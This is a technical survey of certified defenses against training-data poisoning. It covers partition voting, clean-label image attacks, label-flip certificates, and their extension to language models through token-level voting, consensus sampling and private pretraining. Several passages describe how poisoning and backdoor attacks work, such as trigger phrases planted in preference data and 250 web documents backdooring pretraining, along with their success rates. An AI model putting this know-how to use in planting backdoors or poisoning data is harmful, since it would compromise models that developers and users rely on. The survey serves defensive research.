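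## Would the guarantees grow if inserted points had to be truthful?

Partition voting assumes that a single inserted example can make a base model give any answer. An attacker who can use false labels can come close to this. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, note that the attacker could insert the target image with a wrong label, which a network that overfits its training data would then repeat. An attacker limited to truthful insertions can't do this, so the certified radius probably understates how many true examples could be inserted without changing the vote.

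No published certificate for neural networks appears to exploit this. Each gives the same radius whether the inserted points are true or false.

### Altered images that keep their correct labels

In most attacks that researchers call "clean-label", the attacker alters the pixels of a genuine photograph and relies on a human labeller to give it the obvious label anyway.

Shafahi and colleagues start from a picture of the class the attacker wants the target to be assigned to, such as a frog. They search for a picture that looks similar but whose features, the values in the network's last hidden layer, nearly match the target's. A network that learns to call this picture a frog tends to call the target a frog too.

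*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) matches gradients instead of features. The attack alters a small set of training images until their gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient that would train the network to mislabel the target. Ordinary training on the altered images then also causes the network to mislabel the target.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested such attacks under the same conditions. In the table, success is the share of attempts in which the target received the attacker's label.

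| Attack | Poisoned images | Victim | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs, original test | 1 | last layer only, dogs against fish | 100% |
| Poison Frogs, original test | 50 | all layers of a pretrained network, CIFAR-10 | about 60% |
| Poison Frogs, common benchmark | 500 | trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 1.33% |
| Witches' Brew, common benchmark | 500 | trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 26% |
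| Witches' Brew, original test | 500 | trained from scratch, CIFAR-10, larger pixel changes | 90% |
| Witches' Brew, original test | about 640 | trained from scratch, ImageNet | 80% |

The one-image attack worked on all 1,099 targets, and the model's overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could always fit the poisoned image exactly. Base models built on pretrained features often also have a single layer to train and few examples. For them, the assumption that one example can change a model's prediction is nearly accurate, at least if the attacker can alter images and knows the feature network.

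Shafahi and colleagues found that one poisoned image is not enough when training can change every layer, because the network adjusts its early layers until they separate that image from the target again. They needed about 50 poisoned images, each blended with a faint copy of the target.

The early success rates also depended heavily on the experimental setup. Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the Poison Frogs setting and measured 92% success, which fell to 51% under more standard training and to 7% when they mirrored the target image. Some of the supposedly clean images were visibly corrupted, including one of a cat that was no longer recognisable.

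The stronger results for Witches' Brew took far more changes than partition voting can certify. Altering 500 images counts as 1,000 insertions and deletions, while DPA's median radius on CIFAR-10 is 9. But these attacks targeted single networks trained on all the data. Far fewer changes might be enough to attack a base model trained on 1,000 images, and the benchmark gives no rule for scaling the numbers down. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the training set size, success rates followed no consistent trend.

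Geiping and colleagues also tested differentially private training as a defense against an attacker who altered 1% of CIFAR-10. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### Genuine images chosen for their effect

An altered photo of a frog is not a truthful insertion, even if everyone agrees that it shows a frog, because nobody took that photo. The limit on pixel changes determines how far the attacker may depart from the truth. Geiping and colleagues observe that without a limit, the best poisoned image is the target itself with the wrong label. If no pixel changes are allowed, their attack does nothing, because it only alters images already in the training set.

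A truthful attacker can still choose which genuine images to add. To make a model mistake a particular cat for a dog, the attacker could look for real photographs of dogs that resemble that cat. This should be much harder than altering pixels when the cat is typical of its class, and easier when the cat is near the boundary between the two classes. The success rates in the table don't measure this kind of attack.

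Labels that are true but incomplete make it easier to poison a model with truthful points. To make a system identify Bob as Alice, Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding Bob to group photographs that include Alice. Their method involves editing the photographs, but a real picture of the two together with the label "Alice" would be both genuine and correctly labelled. Many ImageNet photographs similarly show several objects and carry one label.

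### When the attacker may change only labels

Restricting the attacker can raise certificates a great deal. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised DPA, a variant for attackers who change labels but not images, has a median radius on CIFAR-10 of 392 label changes, compared with 9 insertions or deletions for plain DPA. The two radii can reasonably be compared because DPA's hash uses only the pixels, so a relabelled image stays in its partition and changes at most one vote.

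The median is 176 label changes on the traffic signs, compared with 20 for plain DPA, and 645 on MNIST, compared with 509. The gain is smallest on MNIST, where models already learn well from very few images.

Telling the digit 1 from the digit 7 is an extreme case. A specialised version of the method classifies 95.5% of test images correctly and certifies all of those against changes to 5,952 of the 13,007 training labels. The images probably fall into two clear groups without any labels, so the labels are needed only to identify which group is which digit.

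The gain depends on trusting the images, because both the shared features and the assignment to partitions depend on the whole set of images. One inserted image, genuine or not, could therefore influence every vote.

Semi-supervised DPA assumes that an attacker can change labels but not images. A truthful attacker can insert chosen images but must label them correctly, so the method's guarantee against 392 label flips does not cover truthful insertions.

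A defender could recover some of the benefit by learning the features only from images collected before the attacker had access and assigning new examples to partitions with a hash. Each inserted example could then affect only one vote, so the radius would cover insertions. But that guarantee would come from the trusted images, and it would hold whether or not the inserted examples were truthful.

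### Counting the changes needed to turn one model

Mohgaonkar and colleagues presented two methods at ICLR 2026 for certifying models against attackers who change labels. The first, EnsembleCert, calculates the fewest label changes that alter an ensemble's vote, given the number needed to make each base model predict each class.

The attacker can also turn a cat vote into a vote for a third class. This reduces cat's lead over dog by one vote instead of two, but it may take fewer label changes. Finding the combination of models that needs the fewest label changes is a version of the knapsack problem, and the time to solve it for each class grows only with the square of the number of models.

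The second method, ScaLabelCert, calculates the numbers for each base model when the models are very wide neural networks. As a network's width grows without limit, training it becomes equivalent to a kernel method, which classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that under strong enough regularisation every training example gets the same weight, whatever the labels are. With two classes, the prediction is then the class whose training examples have the larger total similarity to the test input.

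Suppose a base model is trained on 20 photographs, ten of cats and ten of dogs. The test image has a similarity of 0.7 to each cat and 0.3 to each dog, on a scale where an image has a similarity of 1 to itself. The similarities total 7 for cat and 3 for dog, so cat leads by 4. Relabelling one cat as a dog moves 0.7 from the cat total to the dog total, which cuts the lead by 1.4. The model therefore withstands two label changes but not three.

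The published method covers only label changes, but in this simple model the same arithmetic works for insertions. The worst false insertion is a copy of the test image labelled "dog", which cuts the lead by 1, so the model withstands four insertions. If no genuine photograph of a dog has similarity above 0.5 to this cat, and no two photographs have negative similarity, then each truthful insertion cuts the lead by at most 0.5 and the model withstands eight.

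In the earlier vote of 30 for cat and 12 for dog, the attacker had to turn ten models. If every model were like this one, that would take 50 false insertions or 90 truthful ones, so the certified radius would rise from 9 to 49 or 89. Looking inside the models multiplies the radius by more than five, and requiring truthful insertions then nearly doubles it. The size of this second gain depends on the closest genuine dog having a similarity of 0.5. If its similarity were 0.8, each model would withstand five truthful insertions, only one more than the four false ones it already withstands.

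To prove the larger radius, a defender would need a limit on how similar any genuine dog photograph could be to this cat, including photographs not yet taken. A large collection of dog photographs can only estimate that limit, and an attacker would look for a photograph that exceeds the estimate. The regularisation must also stay strong enough after the insertions. If similarities never exceed 1, it is enough to set the kernel method's penalty parameter no higher than 1/(n + r), where n is the number of training examples in the partition and r is the number of insertions.

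The results for label changes are promising. On CIFAR-10, with the same kind of wide network, EnsembleCert certifies a median of 219 label changes using 10 partitions, while partition voting certifies 173 using 1,000. On MNIST, EnsembleCert's median is 356 with 12 partitions, and partition voting's is 82 with 1,200. But 219 is well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reached on CIFAR-10 with a different base model, even though Mohgaonkar and colleagues take their median over correctly classified images only, which tends to raise it.

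The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has width w, the difference in output from an infinitely wide network shrinks slowly, roughly as ln(w)/√w. Both methods also use features learned from all the unlabelled images, so they assume, like semi-supervised DPA, that the images are trustworthy.

### Bounding the whole training run

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, analyse a single network and need no ensemble. They compute a range for each weight that contains every value the attacker could cause:

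1. Start each range at the weight's initial value.
2. For the next batch, bound the gradient that each example could produce for any weights within the current ranges.
3. Add the worst effect of the examples the attacker may have poisoned in that batch, and widen the ranges accordingly.
4. After the last batch, certify a prediction if every set of weights within the ranges gives the same label.

If the attacker can add arbitrary points, the defender must also clip each example's gradient, as in DP-SGD, because an unbounded gradient would make the ranges infinite.

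The calculation typically less than doubles the training time, whereas DPA needed 3,000 models in the comparison on MNIST. But the ranges are loose because the method lets the attacker choose the worst poison for each weight separately, although no real set of examples could be the worst for all of them at once. DPA did better at every budget in that comparison, which covered label changes.

This method can certify against altered images with unchanged labels, the kind used in Poison Frogs and Witches' Brew. Sosnin and colleagues tested it by further training the last layer of a network already trained on retina scans, using batches of 6,000 scans. Once the attacker could alter about 500 scans per batch by more than 0.02 per pixel, the guaranteed accuracy fell below the network's accuracy before the extra training. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.02 is about 5 of 255 brightness levels,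 while Witches' Brew typically uses 8 or 16.

An earlier certificate by Weber and colleagues also covers altered images with unchanged labels. According to Levine and Feizi, it tolerates a total distortion of at most 2 across 13,007 images of handwritten digits, where changing one pixel from black to white counts as 1. On the same scale, Witches' Brew could add a total distortion of up to about 39 when it alters 500 CIFAR-10 images by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel.

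Covering truthful insertions would require changing how the method of Sosnin and colleagues budgets insertions and limits their gradients. The budget applies to each batch, so a defender who expects 100 insertions in total has to allow for 100 in every batch, which protects against a much stronger attacker than the real one. The insertions must also not move clean examples between batches. More fundamentally, the defender would have to replace the clipping limit with the range of gradients that genuine, correctly labelled examples can produce. The method can describe all the images within a small distance of a known image, but nobody has a comparable description of all genuine photographs.

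### Rules that true examples cannot damage

Learning theory avoids having to describe genuine photographs by assuming that the true rule belongs to a known class. Under this assumption, truthful insertions are harmless for some classes.

Suppose a patient is healthy exactly when each of ten blood measurements lies within some fixed range. A learner can output the smallest ranges that contain all the healthy patients in the training data. Adding a correctly labeled healthy patient can only widen these ranges towards the true ones, and adding a correctly labeled sick patient changes nothing. So no number of truthful insertions can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. After 1,000 random training examples, the rule mislabels at most about 2% of new patients on average. But one sick patient labeled "healthy" can stretch the ranges to cover any chosen patient. A correct prediction of "sick"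 thus has an unlimited radius against truthful insertions and a radius of 0 against arbitrary ones.

Linear rules, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, behave much worse. Blum and colleagues proved that no learner of linear rules can withstand unlimited truthful insertions if examples can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. A straight line can separate any single point on a circle from the rest, so correctly labelled neighbours never determine that point's label. If there is a gap between the classes, learning becomes possible, but the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of features. A last layer on top of a pretrained network is a linear rule, often with hundreds or thousands of features.

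For classes of limited complexity in general, Blum and colleagues found that the clean data needed to withstand truthful insertions grows almost in proportion to the number of insertions. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* gives a proportional relationship for attackers who may replace examples with false ones. So in the worst case, truthfulness hardly changes how the tolerable budget grows with the size of the training set, although it may improve the constant. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that when attackers may use false examples, learning and certification remain possible if the budget grows more slowly than the training set, but a budget that grows in proportion to it can drive the error towards 100%.

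These results offer little for neural networks. Blum and colleagues' protection covers only inputs where all the rules that fit the clean data agree. A large network can fit almost any labels, so the rules it could learn disagree nearly everywhere outside the training set. Training favours some of those rules over others, which is why networks generalise, but nobody has shown that this preference is stable under truthful insertions. Larsen and colleagues give an example in which correct extra data ruins a nearly optimal learner, which is a reason not to assume such stability.

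A defender who relied on truthfulness would also have to verify it for every accepted example. Separate budgets for false and truthful insertions would be safer. In the model with 20 photographs, where the closest genuine dog has a similarity of 0.5, the prediction stays the same if the number of false insertions plus half the number of truthful ones is at most 4.

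## Do the certificates extend to language models?

The certificates described so far protect a single label from a short list. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapt partition voting to this setting and claim the first poisoning certificates for generated text. Their certificates cover fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task.

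### Why a label certificate is not enough

Suppose an ensemble generates the lab instruction "Add 2.3g of CuSO4", and the defender computes DPA's radius for every token. The models vote on each token given the text before it, so each radius after the first holds only if the earlier tokens stay the same. If an attacker can change "Add" to "Pipette", the later radii no longer apply. The quantity "2.3g" also spans about four tokens, so no single radius covers it.

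Treating the whole answer as one label doesn't work either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers. Models rarely write exactly the same long answer, so the votes are split among many answers and the radius is close to zero.

Many changes are also harmless. An answer about cleaning a kitchen counter may begin with "You" or "To", but it must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two properties:

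- An answer is stable at budget r if no training set within r changes alters any of its tokens, up to a stated length.
- An answer is valid at budget r if no such training set makes the ensemble produce a harmful output that the defender has named in advance.

### Counting votes against a named output

To certify validity with Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), the defender trains one model on each partition, as in DPA, and then calculates how many votes an attacker must change to make the harmful token win.

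Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of an answer, and 9 choose "You", 7 "To" and 4 "First". The defender wants to rule out "Mix", which has no votes and loses ties. If "You" wins its ties, DPA's radius is 1, because two insertions can make "To" win by 9 to 7. Making "Mix" win takes more insertions, since it needs more votes than each of the other three tokens. The attack with the fewest insertions takes each vote from whichever token is leading at that point.

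| Insertions | You | To | First | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Five insertions are not enough to make "Mix" win, because it would have 5 votes and either "You" or "To" would have at least 6 of the other 15. The answer is therefore valid at a budget of 5 but stable only at a budget of 1.

In general, let v be the number of votes the harmful token already has, and V_c the number for each other token c. After r insertions the harmful token has at most v + r votes, so every other token must fall to v + r − 1 or below. The attack can succeed only if

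Σ_c max(0, V_c − (v + r − 1)) ≤ r.

The defender certifies every budget below the smallest r that satisfies this. As in DPA, the calculation assumes that one insertion can make a model vote for any token.

Ghitu and Wicker's formula for TPA seems to contain a slip. It gives the number of votes the harmful token ends up with, not the number it has to gain. The two are equal when the harmful token starts with no votes, as "Mix" does. But if 500 models split 300 to 200 between a safe token and a harmful one, 51 insertions are enough to make the harmful one win, while the formula gives 250.

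### From one token to a sentence

The ensemble chooses each token by vote, and every model then continues from the same text. Suppose each of the first ten tokens has a radius of at least r. Then r insertions can't change the first token, so the models receive the same text before voting on the second, which can't change either, and so on through the tenth. The radius of the whole stretch is the smallest of the ten, so extending the text can lower the radius but never raise it. The models sample tokens with some randomness, so the proof requires fixed seeds, as in DPA.

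For validity, the defender gives the models the prompt and the first few tokens of the harmful phrase, then computes how many insertions would make the next token win. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest result over the phrase. This is cautious, because an attacker who wants the whole phrase has to win every token in it. But the certificate covers only the exact wording, so a different sentence that gives the same dangerous advice needs its own.

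Voting on every token is slow because all the models must wait for each result. Ghitu and Wicker also let each model generate five tokens on its own before voting on the whole phrase. This takes fewer rounds of voting, but the votes are split among more options as the phrases get longer.

### Tool calls with 500 partitions

Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment concerns agents, models that call external software to carry out a request. They split 50,000 examples of requests that each require one of 150 tools into 500 partitions of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each partition. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They counted every valid tool call other than the ensemble's own choice as harmful.

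| Model | Correct tool | Median radius | Time per answer on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40% | none | 0.3 s |
| 500 copies, last three layers tuned | 54% | 163 | about 25 s |
| 500 copies, all layers tuned | 67% | 249 | 150 s |

Training all 500 copies took less than two hours. A defender could bring the time per answer back to 0.3 seconds by running all the copies in parallel, but this would require correspondingly more hardware. Ghitu and Wicker do not report the accuracy of one model tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost to partitioning is unknown.

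A radius of 249 is 0.5% of the training set, about 28 times the share that DPA certifies on CIFAR-10. Each model can learn from just 100 examples because it has already learned the language and much of the task.

But the figure of 249 needs checking. A true radius of 249 requires at least 499 of the 500 models to agree, and this would have to happen on half of the test requests, although the ensemble picks the wrong tool a third of the time. That is possible, since all the copies start from the same weights and may share mistakes. The error in the printed formula would also produce such numbers, because it gives 250 whenever the models split between two tools, however close the vote. If Ghitu and Wicker used the formula as printed, the true radii are smaller.

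### Preference training with 20 partitions

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of responses in which people marked the one they preferred. Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs into 20 partitions and trained three small models this way. They compared DPA with Run-Off Election, which adds a second round of voting between the two leading tokens. The table shows the share of prompts for which they certified the first token as stable and, in brackets, the average number of tokens certified from the start of the answer.

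| Model and method | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes | 7 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, DPA | 94.6% (6.1) | 83.2% (2.8) | 70.2% (1.4) | 58.5% (0.7) | 45.5% (0.5) |
| OLMo-1B, run-off | 100% (8.1) | 99.6% (6.6) | 96.3% (3.7) | 85.5% (1.9) | 62.0% (0.8) |
| Gemma2-2B, DPA | 86.3% (5.8) | 66.2% (2.6) | 45.2% (1.3) | 26.8% (0.6) | 9.6% (0.3) |
| Gemma2-2B, run-off | 100% (8.3) | 98.9% (5.9) | 90.6% (3.2) | 72.5% (1.7) | 42.4% (0.8) |
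| Qwen1.5-4B, DPA | 91.8% (6.3) | 79.7% (3.5) | 67.4% (2.1) | 50.2% (1.2) | 22.5% (0.5) |
| Qwen1.5-4B, run-off | 100% (8.0) | 99.2% (7.7) | 94.8% (4.5) | 80.1% (2.7) | 53.9% (1.3) |

Ghitu and Wicker require a lead of at least 2r + 1 votes to certify r changes, so with 20 models DPA can certify nine changes only when the vote is unanimous. The run-off helps far more here than on images. This is probably because many models split their first votes among tokens that mean nearly the same, such as "I" and "You", but vote the same way when only two tokens remain. The 100% results are still surprising, since they imply that the second round was not nearly tied on any prompt.

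Even with the run-off, a defender can guarantee only about eight tokens against one change and about one token against nine.

The validity certificates cover more text. The named harmful output was the less safe response in each preference pair. TPA blocked this response for an average of 20 to 25 tokens against one change and 8 or 9 tokens against nine. Against nine changes, it certified the first token for 55% of prompts with OLMo, 26% with Gemma and 39% with Qwen. The figure of more than 90% in the paper's introduction comes from a collective certificate over batches of 100 prompts.

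A stability certificate guarantees that the first token can't change, so it also proves validity for any token other than the ensemble's own choice. At seven and nine changes, the run-off vote certified stability on more prompts than TPA certified validity, for all three models. The two experiments used slightly different sampling settings, but the results suggest that a defender who wants validity should start from the run-off vote.

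High certified numbers can also result from generic answers. When Ghitu and Wicker used five-token phrases, later phrases were often more robust than earlier ones because the models had fallen back on stock refusals, such as apologizing that they couldn't help. They found that this effect was stronger when each model had little data.

### Attacks on the ensemble

Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned about 10% of the preference pairs so that the model would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks, whenever the prompt ended with a fixed question. They measured success by how much more often the model mentioned the subject than a clean model did. For OLMo, the attack's highest success rate fell from 48.9% on a single model to 5.7% on the ensemble. It fell from 40.5% to 2.9% for Qwen and from 13.3% to 1.1% for Gemma.

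The certificates can't explain this protection, because at a 10% poisoning rate all 20 partitions contain poisoned examples. The training schedule may explain part of it. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each ensemble member for 250, so the members may have learned less of everything, including the backdoor.

Smaller attacks are closer to the certified range. In the main setting of *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on instruction tuning, the attacker gets about 1% of the training pairs, for example 10, and uses no special trigger phrase. With 20 partitions, a defender can certify at most 9 insertions.

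### The pretrained model is outside the proof

As with pretrained image features, these certificates assume that nobody tampered with the model from which all the copies start. If that model contains a backdoor, all the copies could vote for the answer the attacker chose. Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't reliably remove such backdoors, and Graf and colleagues point out that repairing the model may require retraining it from scratch.

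A certificate for pretraining would have to cover as many documents as an attacker can place on the web. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, regardless of model size. To certify 250 insertions, a defender needs at least 500 separately pretrained models that all agree, each trained on 1/500 of the corpus.

Their largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Split among 500 models, that text would give each one 520 million tokens, enough for 26 million parameters at the same ratio. A corpus of 13 trillion tokens would give each model 26 billion tokens, enough for 1.3 billion parameters. To answer by vote, the defender would have to run all 500 models, which would take about as much computation per token as one model with 650 billion parameters, the size the whole corpus could support at the same ratio.

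The models are also unlikely to vote unanimously. If the winning token typically leads by 40 percentage points, certifying 250 insertions takes 1,250 models, each with about 520 million parameters. These models would probably agree less often than fine-tuned copies do, because they would share no pretrained weights.

The defender could assign documents to partitions by website, so that one hostile site changes only one vote. But then 499 of the 500 models would be trained without Wikipedia, which, according to Graf and colleagues, makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a modern corpus.

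### What a privately pretrained model certifies

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD on a corpus of 13 trillion tokens. Its differential privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Group privacy turns these two numbers into very small certificates. With two possible answers, the winning answer needs more than about 93% of the probability for the formulas to certify even one inserted sequence, so a 90-to-10 split certifies none. Even if every possible training run gave the same answer, the formulas would certify at most 12 sequences.

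Most users have one trained model rather than several that vote, so a bound on the probability that an attack succeeds is more useful to them. If clean training would produce a certain bad behaviour in one run out of a million, the probability after six inserted sequences is at most about 16%. After seven, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

As with images, one pair of ε and δ understates the guarantee. Sinha and colleagues used 100,000 steps, noise of 0.614 clipping norms and batches of about 518,000 sequences. If the corpus contains about 12.7 billion sequences, each one enters a given batch with probability q = 0.0000408. When the noise is smaller than the clipping norm, the approximate shift from one inserted sequence is

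q × √(steps × (e^(1/σ²) − 1)) = 0.047 standard deviations.

By this estimate, a 90-to-10 vote would withstand about 27 inserted sequences. But to use the larger radius, the defender would have to estimate the vote by pretraining many such models, and each training run used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips.

VaultGemma's guarantee also falls short because it covers only single sequences. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would fill roughly 410 sequences. The training pipeline could sample a document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately under the guarantee, so the 250 documents could fill nearly 2,900. The pipeline also packs several documents into one sequence and splits long ones. If it packs them end to end, one inserted document could shift the boundaries of many later sequences, which the guarantee doesn't cover. VaultGemma also uses a vocabulary that Google built without differential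 privacy.

The guarantee reduces quality a lot. The table compares VaultGemma with GPT-2, an older 1.5-billion-parameter model, and with a Gemma 3 model of VaultGemma's size, which Google trained without differential privacy and with a newer recipe.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% |
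| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that today's privately trained models are about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the same three models by FactScore, the share of statements in a generated text that a reference source supports. On questions about AI, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, Gemma 3 51.9% and GPT-2 27.7%. On science, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, barely above GPT-2's 39.1%, while Gemma 3 scored 50.4%.

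### Guarantees about the whole model

Other recent work on language-model training proves limits on how far the whole model can move, but does not certify any particular answer. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, protect preference training against an attacker who reverses up to K preferences. They study a simplified model whose score for each response is a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing a pair shifts its gradient by a constant amount that depends only on how much the two responses' features differ. The defender can compute this amount for every pair before training and remove the K pairs with the largest values, without knowing which ones the attacker reversed.

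If the data contains N pairs, the surviving reversals can shift the average gradient by at most K/(N − K) times the largest remaining value. Removing genuine pairs adds another error, which Yang and colleagues also bound. The result limits how far the trained model's answers can differ on average from those of a cleanly trained model, if training stays within a bounded region. It does not cover inserted pairs. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) also bounds the overall quality of a model trained on corrupted preferences, not individual outputs.

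Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider a service that keeps learning from user feedback. Their attacker watches how the model responds and adjusts the poison, whereas the attacker in a partition certificate fixes the whole training set before training. They prove limits on the damage such an attacker can do. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extend the earlier method of computing a range for every weight. Their version gives tighter bounds and handles added, removed and altered examples in one framework. They suggest combining the method with voting, but don't apply it to generated text.

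### Trusting most of the models instead of most of the data

A certificate that covers a limited number of inserted examples doesn't help if an attacker controls an entire data supplier. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, assume that the developer knows which supplier provided each example. They fine-tune one model per supplier and use these models to jointly generate new training responses, in which each token's probability depends on the support of all the models. They then train a fresh model on these responses, so users need to run only one model.

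In one test, two suppliers both taught the model to end answers with a joke, but each also taught it to start with a different unwanted word. The method kept the joke and suppressed the unwanted words, but this result is experimental and not certified. The same design could be certified if the attacker couldn't change the prompts and every token the ensemble wrote for the new training set had a radius of at least r, because the final model would then learn from identical data. The proof would fail if even one token among thousands of responses had a smaller radius.

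In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) prove a guarantee that doesn't require the defender to name a harmful phrase. It assumes that at least s of k models are safe, without anyone knowing which.

1. Pick a model at random and let it write an answer.
2. Ask all k models how probable that answer is. Accept it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
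3. If the answer is rejected, start again, and decline to answer after R attempts.

The probability of an unsafe answer is then at most R times the average for the s safest models. Suppose one of five models has a backdoor and gives a malicious answer with probability 0.9, while the other four would each give it with probability one in a million. With s = 4, the procedure accepts that answer about 6 times in a million each time it is drawn, and with R = 10 the total probability of producing it is at most 1 in 100,000.

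Combining this with partitions would give a certificate against insertions. If r inserted documents can affect at most r of k separately trained models, the defender sets s to k − r, and the unaffected models are the same as if they had been trained on clean data. In pretraining, the approach has the same problem as voting, because each model still learns from only 1/k of the corpus.

The procedure also declines to answer when the models' probabilities overlap too little. Suppose we average the s lowest probabilities the models give each possible answer, then add up these averages over all answers. If the total is 0.01, the procedure declines about 90% of the time with R = 10. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation, since earlier experiments found that even harmless language models may overlap very little. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), saves the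 rejected answers and, on a coin toss, returns one of the best supported instead of declining.
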